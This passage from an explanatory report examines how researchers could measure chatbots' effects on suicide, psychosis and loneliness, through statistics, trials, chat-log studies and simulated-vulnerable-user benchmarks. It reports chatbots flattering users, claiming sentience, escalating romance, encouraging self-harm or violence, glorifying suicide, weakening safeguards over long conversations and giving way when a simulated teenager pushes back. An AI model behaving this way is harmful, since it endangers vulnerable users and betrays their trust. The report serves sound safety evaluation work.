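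The contents of the log can still be good evidence. If a man wrote that he wanted to tell his brother, the chatbot advised against it, and he then said he would keep quiet, the chatbot probably contributed to his isolation. A log that shows only that he was in despair is much weaker evidence, because despair is common among people who die by suicide, whether or not they use a chatbot.

The same caution applies to psychosis. It often begins in the late teens and twenties, so many people will be using chatbots heavily when they first become ill.

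### A 1% change in either direction

If chatbots raised the suicide rate among these users by 1%, there would be 720 extra deaths a year, or 72 times the ten suicides documented for 2025. The deaths would be spread over many countries, and nobody could tell which ones were extra.

Global statistics could not show any suicides caused by chatbots, because WHO's latest estimates end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. National figures are more recent, but a small rise would still be hard to detect. If the United States has 18% of 800 million users, or about 144 million, roughly 20,400 of them would die by suicide in a year at the national rate. A 1% rise among these users would add about 200 deaths to a national total of around 48,000, which would typically vary by about 220 through chance alone.

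The US suicide rate rose 5% from 2020 to 2022, which meant more than 2,000 extra deaths a year. Most of that rise came before ChatGPT existed. According to a WHO passage reproduced by Human Progress, the global rate fell 35% between 2000 and 2021, while the rate in the Americas rose 17%. Even if chatbots raised the rate among American users by 10%, the extra deaths would be slightly fewer than the increase from 2020 to 2022, and researchers would struggle to separate them from the effects of drugs, debt or access to care.

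A 1% fall, or 720 fewer deaths a year, would be just as hard to see. Such a fall could happen if chatbots kept people company or persuaded them to phone someone. Some users say that a chatbot stopped them from attempting suicide, but coroners' records don't show prevented deaths. The documented cases are compatible with a small net harm, a small net benefit or almost no effect.

The net effect can also hide serious harm. If chatbots caused 2,000 deaths a year and prevented 2,000 others, the total would not change, but a company could still save many lives by removing the harmful replies and keeping the helpful ones. A net benefit would not excuse avoidable deaths, just as a surgeon's successful operations do not excuse a careless one.

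### How researchers could measure the effect

Comparing suicide rates directly would take an enormous study. The table shows how many people each of two groups would need, if followed for a year, to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual statistical threshold. The 5% rate of self-harm in the last row is invented.

| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
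| A 1% rise in suicide, from 9 to 9.09 per 100,000 | About 1.75 billion |
| A 10% rise in suicide, from 9 to 9.9 per 100,000 | About 18 million |
| A rise in hospital-treated self-harm from 5% to 5.5% in a high-risk group | About 31,000 |

No study will detect the 1% change in suicide this way. The last row is realistic for a country with good health records, so researchers should probably start with hospital treatment among people already at risk.

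Such a study would have to link chatbot use to medical outcomes. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues propose that clinicians file brief reports of suspected episodes and invite patients to donate their transcripts. Researchers would then link these to admissions, medication changes and self-harm in the patients' health records. UCSF and Stanford University have planned a study comparing patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment. Dates are especially useful. If a patient stopped sleeping two weeks before the long conversations began, the chatbot is less likely to have started the illness, though it could still have made it worse.

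Linked records from patients alone would not be enough, because they leave out people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. Researchers could compare people admitted with psychosis to people of the same age and sex who had a similar psychiatric history but no admission. Heavier chatbot use among the admitted patients would be a reason for concern, but it could still be a symptom of psychosis rather than a cause.

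Model releases offer a way around this problem, because their timing doesn't depend on any user's illness. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on a ChatGPT forum, found that posts about emotional attachment and mental health support began to rise shortly after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. That suggests a new model can change how people use a chatbot, although forum posts don't measure illness. When everyone gets a model at about the same time, anything else that changes that month could also explain a rise.

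A staggered release would be much better. Suppose a company introduced a model in one group of regions six months before another. If psychosis admissions in the early regions rose from 10,000 to 11,000 over that period, while those in the late regions rose from 10,000 to 10,400, the estimated effect would be:

(11,000 − 10,000) − (10,400 − 10,000) = 600 extra admissions

The 400 in the late regions represent what would have happened anyway. This assumes that both groups of regions would otherwise have followed the same trend, which researchers could check against earlier years. The same method could test a new safeguard, and it would give much better evidence than a count of deaths about whether safety training works. If the company chose at random who got the model first, the release would be a randomized trial.

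Hospitals could immediately start on a simpler measure, asking patients about their AI use. Bergson and colleagues, Shah and Morrin, and a paper in JAMA Psychiatry described by Carroll in *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* all recommend asking. For the answers to be useful for research, staff would have to ask every patient, including those admitted for unrelated reasons, the same questions: which chatbot they use, for how many hours a day, since when and for what. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients mention their chatbot but not what they tell it, so a yes-or-no question would miss the most important information. Recorded cases would jump as soon as staff began to ask, and newspapers would almost certainly misreport the jump as an epidemic.

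Coroners could get a comparison group by asking the same questions after fatal accidents as after suicides. A finding that 60% of people who died by suicide had used a chatbot in their last month would be much less alarming if 58% of similar people who died in accidents had too. The Guardian (2026) reported in March on a British inquest where the coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, had read the dead man's exchanges with ChatGPT. He voiced concern about AI but felt unable to act because of its growing scope. Coroners would at least have the power to record the same few facts at every inquest.

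### Consent, privacy and company access

Someone manic may agree to share all their chats and regret it a month later, and someone who believes that ChatGPT is spying on them will probably refuse. A study limited to people who consent could therefore miss many of the worst cases. Researchers could ask again after recovery, but the dead can't consent, and their relatives may not know the password or want strangers to read the messages. Ethics boards can waive consent for research on existing medical records, as Vanderbilt's did, but a waiver is much harder to justify for months of private conversations.

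Researchers could sometimes link chatbot use to medical records without seeing the conversations. A company could send a trusted third party a coded identifier for each account, with the dates of use, the model and the number of days with risk signals. A health authority could send matching codes with dates of admission or death. The third party would join the two sets, remove the codes, and let approved researchers analyse the result on a secure computer. Morrin and colleagues recommend similar protections, such as storing identifying details separately and strictly limiting access. Matching would fail for people who used a false name or never logged in. The risk of identifying patients also limits what researchers can publish. For example, the Aarhus team could not describe its 38 cases individually.

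Denmark can link its health records, and South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a British search of anonymised psychiatric records. But hospitals have no record of which model a patient was using in a given week, or for how many hours. Only the companies have that information for all their users, and they may be reluctant to share it while they face dozens of lawsuits, because a study that found harm would help the plaintiffs. A regulator could require them to share it, or a court could order it as part of a settlement. Otherwise, researchers will mostly have to rely on patients who remember what they used and are willing to say.

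## Studies that follow people over weeks and months

Hospital records mostly begin with the crisis. To learn what happened in the weeks before it, researchers have to follow people while they use a chatbot or collect their conversations afterwards. This is especially important for cumulative harm, because any single message or reply may look harmless.

### How small steps add up

Morrin and colleagues argue that a person's mental health can get worse even if the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. They point to compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and attention that narrows to the chatbot. They use an invented example to show how these could build on one another.

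A warehouse manager asks a chatbot to help find a pattern in late deliveries. The chatbot calls this a sharp observation and makes him a spreadsheet, and he starts coming back every evening. In the second week, he complains that his colleagues don't see the pattern. The chatbot replies that it is frustrating when people don't follow something you have worked hard on. In the third week, he mentions that he skipped his brother's birthday to keep working, and the chatbot tells him that it's fine to protect time for what matters to him. In the fourth week, he writes at four in the morning that ideas are coming too fast for him to sleep. The chatbot suggests that he write them down and rest when he can, then asks which one he would like to start with. In the fifth week, he says that the delays are messages meant for him. The chatbot says it can see why he feels that way and offers three explanations,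 including his. Two days later he is in hospital with mania.

A reviewer who saw these replies one at a time would probably pass the first four, because they contain no dangerous instructions and one recommends rest. Someone who read them in order would see a man giving up his evenings, his relationship with his brother and his sleep, and a chatbot going along with it each time.

Repeated agreement can turn a passing idea into a conviction, even in someone who reasons sensibly. Suppose the manager gives his idea a 1% chance of being right and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a right idea as with a wrong one. Each agreement then doubles the odds. They start at 1 to 99, and after seven agreements they are 128 to 99, so he thinks he is probably right. After ten he is 91% sure. His mistake is his assumption about the chatbot, because if it agrees with right and wrong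 ideas equally often, its agreement is no evidence.

OpenAI described a similar risk in August 2025. If a user said they could drive around the clock because two nights without sleep had shown them they were invincible, ChatGPT might treat this as play and, by responding with curiosity, "subtly reinforce it". The company said it was working on an update that would lead ChatGPT to explain the danger and recommend rest.

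No study has followed a large group of people through this whole sequence, from the first evening with a chatbot to hospital admission. Researchers have studied parts of it by reading complete chat histories or by assigning people to different chatbots for a few weeks.

### What complete chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues read the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, all of whom showed signs of delusional thinking. The logs covered 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longer half contained more than 90% of all messages. A test of a few messages would not resemble these longer conversations.

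The researchers drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots do, such as stating a delusion or claiming to be conscious. Google's Gemini 3 then labelled every message, using the three messages before it as context. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority of the human raters 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also checked every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent.

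Chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. One person started using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

The researchers also found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long, allowing for how far along it already was. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These replies may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have both talked longer and started the romance.

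The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in crisis. When people expressed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When they expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. It encouraged violence in a third of cases according to most of the paper, but in 17% according to one passage. One of the 19 people died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

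These results are appalling, but they come from people chosen because something had gone wrong. Without logs from similar people who stayed well, we can't tell which of the 28 behaviours are associated with harm. For example, GPT-4o may also have told millions of users who stayed well that their ideas were historic.

### Health advice and the user's own history

A larger collection of histories comes from people who did not have to report any harm to take part. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a website for paid online tasks. The users donated their complete histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Of these, 15,555 were about health.

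A Google model rated the safety of each health reply from 1 to 7, once from the recent conversation alone and once with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as an illness, a medicine or a period of distress. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and 3 or less counted as high-risk. The second rating was possible only for the 5,657 conversations whose users had already revealed something relevant.

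| Country | All health conversations, without history | Conversations with a known history, rated without it | The same conversations, rated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% high-risk | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 36.5% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe became high-risk once the model had the user's history, while fewer than a tenth of the risky ones became safe. The biggest change was in fitness advice, where the high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points. Conversations about emotional wellbeing also changed a great deal, with the high-risk share in India rising from 40.7% to 61.7%.

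The percentages are probably less reliable than the direction of the change. A model may simply become more cautious after reading a list of someone's illnesses, and no clinician rated the same conversations for comparison. ChatGPT may also not have had access to everything in the profile when it replied. "High-risk" describes the advice, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had no information on whether anyone followed it or became ill.

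The researchers also found that the high-risk share rose with each main generation of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. This counts against the claim that each new model is safer, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's results on suicide and psychosis, because most of these conversations were about other things. Scoring a conversation by its worst reply makes long conversations more likely to score badly, and the researchers suggest that newer models may keep people talking for longer. If so, part of the rise could come from length alone, though longer conversations would also give users more chances to receive bad advice.

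### Trials lasting weeks

Unlike histories, randomized trials can show what would have happened with a different chatbot or none, because they assign people to each group by chance. Four trials have followed several hundred people or more for at least two weeks.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Their study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, was a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

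In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to a chatbot that tries to befriend them. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push it towards or away from a trait, to make five versions of the same model, from cold and formal to very warm. They recruited 2,028 British adults to each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or politics.

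*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of chatbot flattery with 1,364 Americans. Every other day, participants discussed personal problems with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, as a comparison, one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites.

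| Trial | Comparison | Effect | No significant effect on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Voice against text | Loneliness 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on a scale of 1 to 4; emotional dependence 0.07 to 0.11 lower on a scale of 1 to 5 | Socialising (expressive voice) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm against cold versions | Sadness when the week's chats ended 6 points higher out of 100; feeling understood 10 points higher | Emotional health, social health |
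| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeing against neutral | Satisfaction with real-life social contact 5.51 instead of 5.70 out of 7 | Time spent with other people |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI against one day | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower; more contact in person | Emotional state, general wellbeing |

The drop in satisfaction in the flattery trial was a fifth of a standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If you picked one person at random from the agreeing group and one from the neutral group, the person from the agreeing group would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect.

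The effects are therefore small, but they are consistent with the early steps of cumulative harm. After three weeks, people with the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Many said it understood them best.

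Kirk and colleagues found that people can grow attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. People initially rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Sadness at the end of each week's chats increased. The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because these people wanted the chatbot more over time but liked it less. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. For warm chatbots and emotional topics compared with cold chatbots and politics, it was one more for every 11 people. This statistic is usually called the "number needed to harm", which makes the result sound worse than it is, because the pattern is based on people's ratings and they could fit it without being ill.

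Some trials found benefits, and others found no significant effect. In the seven-day study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely right after talking to a companion chatbot, and on four of the days they were significantly less lonely than a control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group over the week. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people used a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the two groups. A chatbot may well improve someone's mood for an evening without changing how lonely they are a month later.

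### Why these trials can't detect rare harm

The trials by Fang, Kirk and Ibrahim followed people for a total of about 300 person-years, even counting the group that had no chatbot. At Scott Alexander's looser estimate of 1 case of AI psychosis per 10,000 people a year, we would expect 0.03 cases, so researchers would have to run all three trials more than 30 times to expect one.

Finding no cases would also prove little. By the rule of three, zero episodes in 300 person-years is compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times Alexander's estimate. A four-week trial would need about 1.3 million people to expect ten cases at Alexander's rate. Both figures assume that the researchers would notice every episode. The trial of warm and cold chatbots had a "Report Harm" button, which participants pressed only for technical problems. That is reassuring about common, obvious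 harms, but a person who is becoming manic may feel wonderful and see nothing to report.

The participants also used chatbots much less than the people who come to harm. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, they averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. They exchanged roughly 300 messages each with ChatGPT, compared with about 20,600 per person in the logs of the 19 people who reported harm.

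The results might also leave out people in crisis. Fang and colleagues excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, so they would not have counted a participant who went into hospital in the second week. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and those most attached to a chatbot might well refuse. Researchers have good ethical reasons not to assign vulnerable people to months of flattery from a chatbot, but as a result these trials provide little evidence about such users.

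A small average increase in loneliness can still add many people to the loneliest group. If loneliness follows a bell curve and everyone becomes 0.1 standard deviations lonelier, the number of people more than three standard deviations above the old average rises by 38%. None of these trials was large enough to check whether the loneliest people change by the same amount as everyone else, more, or not at all.

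### Safeguards in long conversations

The trials mostly involved short sessions, where safeguards work best. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards are meant to prevent. A model bases each reply on the whole conversation, so a long run of agreeable replies may make another one more likely.

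Microsoft had already seen this problem in 2023, when it temporarily limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after finding that long ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. Morrin and colleagues also describe a graph that OpenAI published in October 2025, from a test of conversations with up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation went on, while the October version stayed more stable. This is fairly good evidence that developers can reduce the decline, at least over 40 turns, a number the warehouse manager would reach in a few evenings.

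Remembering more of one conversation doesn't help a chatbot detect warning signs from another. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry earlier warning signs into later conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user describes a plan to hurt someone on Monday and asks an ordinary-looking question on Thursday, the note can show why the question is dangerous.

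OpenAI reported gains in safe replies of between 16% and 52%, depending on the test, but these are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A gain of 39%, for instance, could mean that the share of safe replies rose from 50% to 70%, or from 70% to 97%. The notes did not appear to make ordinary conversations worse, since users in OpenAI's tests had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them.

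The summaries are a sensible response to the problem Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found, where a reply looks safe only to someone who doesn't know the user. But they cover only suicide, self-harm and violence. The manager mentioned none of these, so ChatGPT would probably have had no reason to write a summary about him. OpenAI also keeps the summaries for a limited time, without saying how long, and a user's decline can take months.

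Such notes also intrude on users' privacy. To notice that someone has stopped sleeping and no longer sees his brother, a company would have to keep a record of his sleep and his family. Many users would dislike such a record more than a note about an explicit threat.

### Is heavy use a symptom or a cause?

Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of distress, as extra showers were for Karthik Sarma's manic patient. This could explain much of the evidence. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, so heavy and light use were not randomly assigned. The differences were also tiny. Each standard deviation of extra daily use was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness on the four-point scale. By contrast, people who started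 one point lonelier than others were still about 0.88 points lonelier at the end.

A longer study has the same difficulty. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship a year later and told the chatbots more about themselves, which fits the idea of growing reliance. Those who were still heavily engaged had lower wellbeing, which the researchers attributed mainly to spending less time with other people in person. But they measured use, social contact and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so some people may instead have lost touch with friends, become unhappy and then turned to a chatbot. The 63% who didn't respond might also have been doing much better or much worse than those who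 did.

The trial that randomly assigned some participants to give up AI for two weeks is the best evidence that chatbot use can contribute to loneliness as well as result from it. The group that gave up AI became less lonely, and two weeks after the trial they were still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. Most had been using ChatGPT for practical tasks, so it could reduce contact with people even for users who don't treat it as a friend.

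Even this evidence has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and by the end of the two weeks the comparison group had lost 26% of its members, compared with 14% of the group that gave up AI. The benefit was no larger for people who used AI for more hours a day, though we would expect it to be larger if daily hours caused the harm. It was larger for people who had had an account for longer.

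Loneliness and chatbot use probably each increase the other. For example, a lonely man might talk to a chatbot, see less of his friends, and then have more reason to talk to it. The trials show that chatbot use can affect loneliness and that a chatbot's manner can affect attachment and satisfaction. They don't show that either leads to psychosis or suicide, but finding no effect on average wellbeing doesn't rule that out.

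Heavy use would still deserve attention if it turned out to be only a symptom. A man who suddenly starts writing to a chatbot at four every morning may be entering a manic episode that has other causes. The company can see the change before his doctor does, and the chatbot's replies could make the episode better or worse.

Companies could test whether late-night chatting causes poor sleep. They could randomly choose half of the users who often chat past midnight, have the chatbot wind down conversations for them at a set hour, and ask everyone in both halves how they slept. If the first group slept no better, late-night chatting would look more like a symptom of sleeplessness than a cause.

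### Counting people over time

Suppose the manager received 750 replies in 40 conversations, and a reviewer would object only to the reply about hidden messages. The chatbot would pass review for 99.9% of the replies and 97.5% of the conversations, but all of them were with one person, who ended up in hospital.

Morrin and colleagues want evaluators to judge the whole dialogue instead of the last reply. They compare the current focus on bad endings to an alcohol programme that helps only people who are already visibly jaundiced. Reading whole dialogues would reveal a belief that hardens over one evening, but not a decline over 40 evenings. The 19 people who shared their logs with Moore and colleagues averaged about 250 conversations each. Anthropic's disempowerment study treated every conversation separately, so it could not have detected a decline across conversations either.

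Cumulative harm is best measured per person over a stated period, such as a month. The rate would be the number of people who came to serious harm, divided by the total number of months that everyone in the study was at risk. More routine messages wouldn't lower this rate. If the harm takes months to develop, researchers would have to keep following each person after the month in which the warning signs first appeared.

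Since serious harm is rare, these studies would also need to measure the steps before it. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking people after a conversation how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how strongly they want to continue, and how they slept that night. They also suggest measuring how many turns pass before the first sign of danger. Longer studies could, for example, measure how many weeks pass between someone's first nightly conversation and their first sleepless night.

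A company that linked its usage logs to health records could report, for example, that of 100,000 people who chatted past 3 a.m. on five nights in two weeks, 40 were in hospital with psychosis or mania within three months. If it randomly assigned users to an older or a newer model, comparing these figures for the two groups would help to show whether the newer model made any difference.

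## Tests with simulated vulnerable users

Deliberately exposing suicidal people to an unsafe chatbot would be unethical, so researchers can have a language model play the suicidal person instead. They give the model a profile and a history, and it talks with a chatbot for 10 or 20 exchanges. Clinicians then score the chatbot's replies or, more often, a second model scores them using a rubric that clinicians helped write or check. Researchers can use the same simulated person to test dozens of chatbots.

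These tests measure how often a chatbot fails when the user is vulnerable. Averages over live traffic hide this rate. If 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a vulnerable user and the chatbot handles half of those badly, it fails vulnerable users 50% of the time, but those failures make up only 0.05% of all conversations. OpenAI's own hard tests also measure the failure rate in such conversations, but outside researchers can choose their own scenarios and compare companies.

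### Simulated teenagers who push back

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reported on 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. At a chosen point they copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, who might accept an offer of help in one copy and decline it in another. A judge model scored the chatbot on whichever of 22 criteria applied, such as checking for immediate danger or not making a diagnosis.

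Each chatbot went through the scenarios with and without a teen-aware system prompt, a set of instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. The prompt included the user's age range and instructions to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid emotional dependence. The failure rate was 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it, and every chatbot improved.

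For the 43.3% figure, the researchers counted each criterion once per scenario and recorded a failure if the chatbot failed it in any version of that scenario. Scenarios had about nine versions on average, so the figure is not the share of conversations that went wrong. Rates for single versions were much lower. In the comparison of teenagers who accepted or declined outside help, chatbots without the prompt failed 19.9% and 23.7% of the time, which is probably closer to what one teenager would experience.

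The prompt worked best on behaviour that it explicitly discouraged. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But with or without the prompt, chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time and failed to respond properly to self-harm close to 75% of the time. Telling a model that the user is a child doesn't seem to help it detect a danger that the child only hints at.

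When the teenager challenged a refusal, failures without the prompt also rose, by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse, 11.8 on mental health diagnosis and 9.7 on medication advice. In one conversation, a simulated 16-year-old with nightmares about an abusive aunt asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether this was PTSD. Claude first replied that it couldn't diagnose anyone. The teenager kept asking and complained of being sent away, and in its seventh reply Claude wrote that PTSD was likely.

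Researchers could read the reasoning that nine of the chatbots saved before replying, and check whether a failure began with a missed warning sign. Noticing the risk helped little by itself. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it noted the risk but didn't plan every necessary step, and 14% when it planned them all. When the reasoning deliberately skipped a step, it was almost always because the teenager had refused help. A counsellor would normally come back to the subject after a refusal, even though dropping it may look like respect for the user's wishes.

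### How risk builds over a conversation

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, built a more adversarial test called SIM-VAIL, which they first released in February 2026. They created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief, permission for something risky or a closer relationship with the chatbot. They tested each profile three times on each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. They instructed the model playing the user to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a failure.

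A judge scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was on a scale of 1 to 10. Scores rose as conversations went on, and were highest and rose most steeply for psychosis and mania. Simulated users without a mental health problem got significantly safer replies to the same six kinds of request. The researchers think ordinary supportiveness is part of the danger. Reassurance, for example, is usually kind but can feed compulsive checking in someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

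They then tested whether one reply could change the course of a conversation by replacing the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and letting the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was safer too, and over five further exchanges its scores stayed about 0.4 points lower than in the unchanged version. The effect is small, but it shows that a bad reply makes the next one worse, so the rise isn't entirely due to the simulated user pushing harder.

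Ten exchanges are few for studying cumulative harm. In the *Peer Review File* published with the study, one reviewer noted that users in recent tragedies had sometimes exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) suggests that short tests miss some failures. The researchers replayed real conversation histories from 18 people who had reported psychological harm and had newer models write the next reply. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases. Adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised this to 41.1%.

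### Companion apps and general chatbots

Both SAFE-Teen and SIM-VAIL tested models through an API, a connection for programmers that leaves out much of what a company adds in its app. Liao, Lim and colleagues tested the public products instead in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, published in October 2026. They simulated six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, at two stages of a crisis: thinking about suicide and planning it. They ran 120 conversations of 20 turns with each of eight chatbot configurations, for a total of 960 conversations.

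A judge model marked harmful behaviour with nine kinds of "red flag", including glorifying suicide, shaming the user and discouraging contact with other people. The researchers defined high-intensity harm as five or more red flags in one conversation.

| Chatbot | Conversations with high-intensity harm |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
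| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

With 120 conversations per chatbot, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude could easily be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and the companion apps is unlikely to be. The definition is crude, because one reply can receive several flags and a mild flag counts as much as a serious one. But the companion apps also did badly on the most serious flags. In 71% of their conversations with a simulated user planning suicide, at least one reply glorified suicide, encouraged the plan or gave harmful instructions.

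The companion apps were often warm and attentive, but they pointed users who were thinking about suicide to crisis help in only 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. At the planning stage, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but still reached the threshold for high-intensity harm in nearly as many. That share rose from 65% to 100% when the danger became explicit, whereas GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10.0%.

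The companion apps tested came from only two companies, and one of the three Character.AI characters was designed to be a bully. All six simulated people lived in Singapore, and their mix of languages may have caused more errors in some models than in others. Six experts approved the rubric's definitions, but nobody reported checking the judge's scores against human scores. These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, though they probably can't explain a difference between 10% and 90%.

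A safety record averaged over all chatbots would mostly reflect ChatGPT, because it has so many more users. Liao and colleagues cite more than 20 million monthly users for Character.AI in 2024. Two of the 16 documented suicides involved Character.AI, or about one per 10 million users. Twelve involved ChatGPT, or about one per 67 million, assuming 800 million users. The difference fits the test results, but two deaths are far too few to establish a rate, and deaths of teenagers may be more likely to become public.

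### Do newer models do better?

These tests provide the best direct evidence on whether newer models fail less often than older ones, because the simulated user stays roughly the same while the model changes. SAFE-Teen tested an older and a newer model from each of three model families. The rates below combine the study's counts for its three areas of risk.

| Older and newer model | Failure rate without the teen-aware prompt | With the prompt |
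|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol | 24%, then 14% | 17%, then 10% |
| Grok 4.5, Grok 4.7 | 52%, then 43% | 22%, then 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon | 61%, then 61% | 44%, then 31% |

The newer model did better in five of the six comparisons. But each newer model also ran at a higher reasoning setting, which let it work through the problem for longer before replying. Without the prompt, Muse Spark 1.3 failed 40% of the time at the lower of two reasoning settings and 29% at the higher one. The improvement between the two OpenAI models is about the same size, so it may have little to do with safety training.

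In SIM-VAIL, newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except that xAI's Grok 4 was worse than Grok 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (safest) average score at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Because Claude models had played both the user and the judge, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still lower than GPT-5's in the main test.

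In the test by Moore and colleagues with replayed histories, 32% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies showed behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief. The share rose to about 50% for GPT-4o, a later model, and then fell to 16% for GPT-5.4. GPT-4 Turbo discouraged self-harm or violence in 13% of the replies where it should have, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's recent models are therefore much better than GPT-4o, but part of that improvement only reverses the decline from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o.

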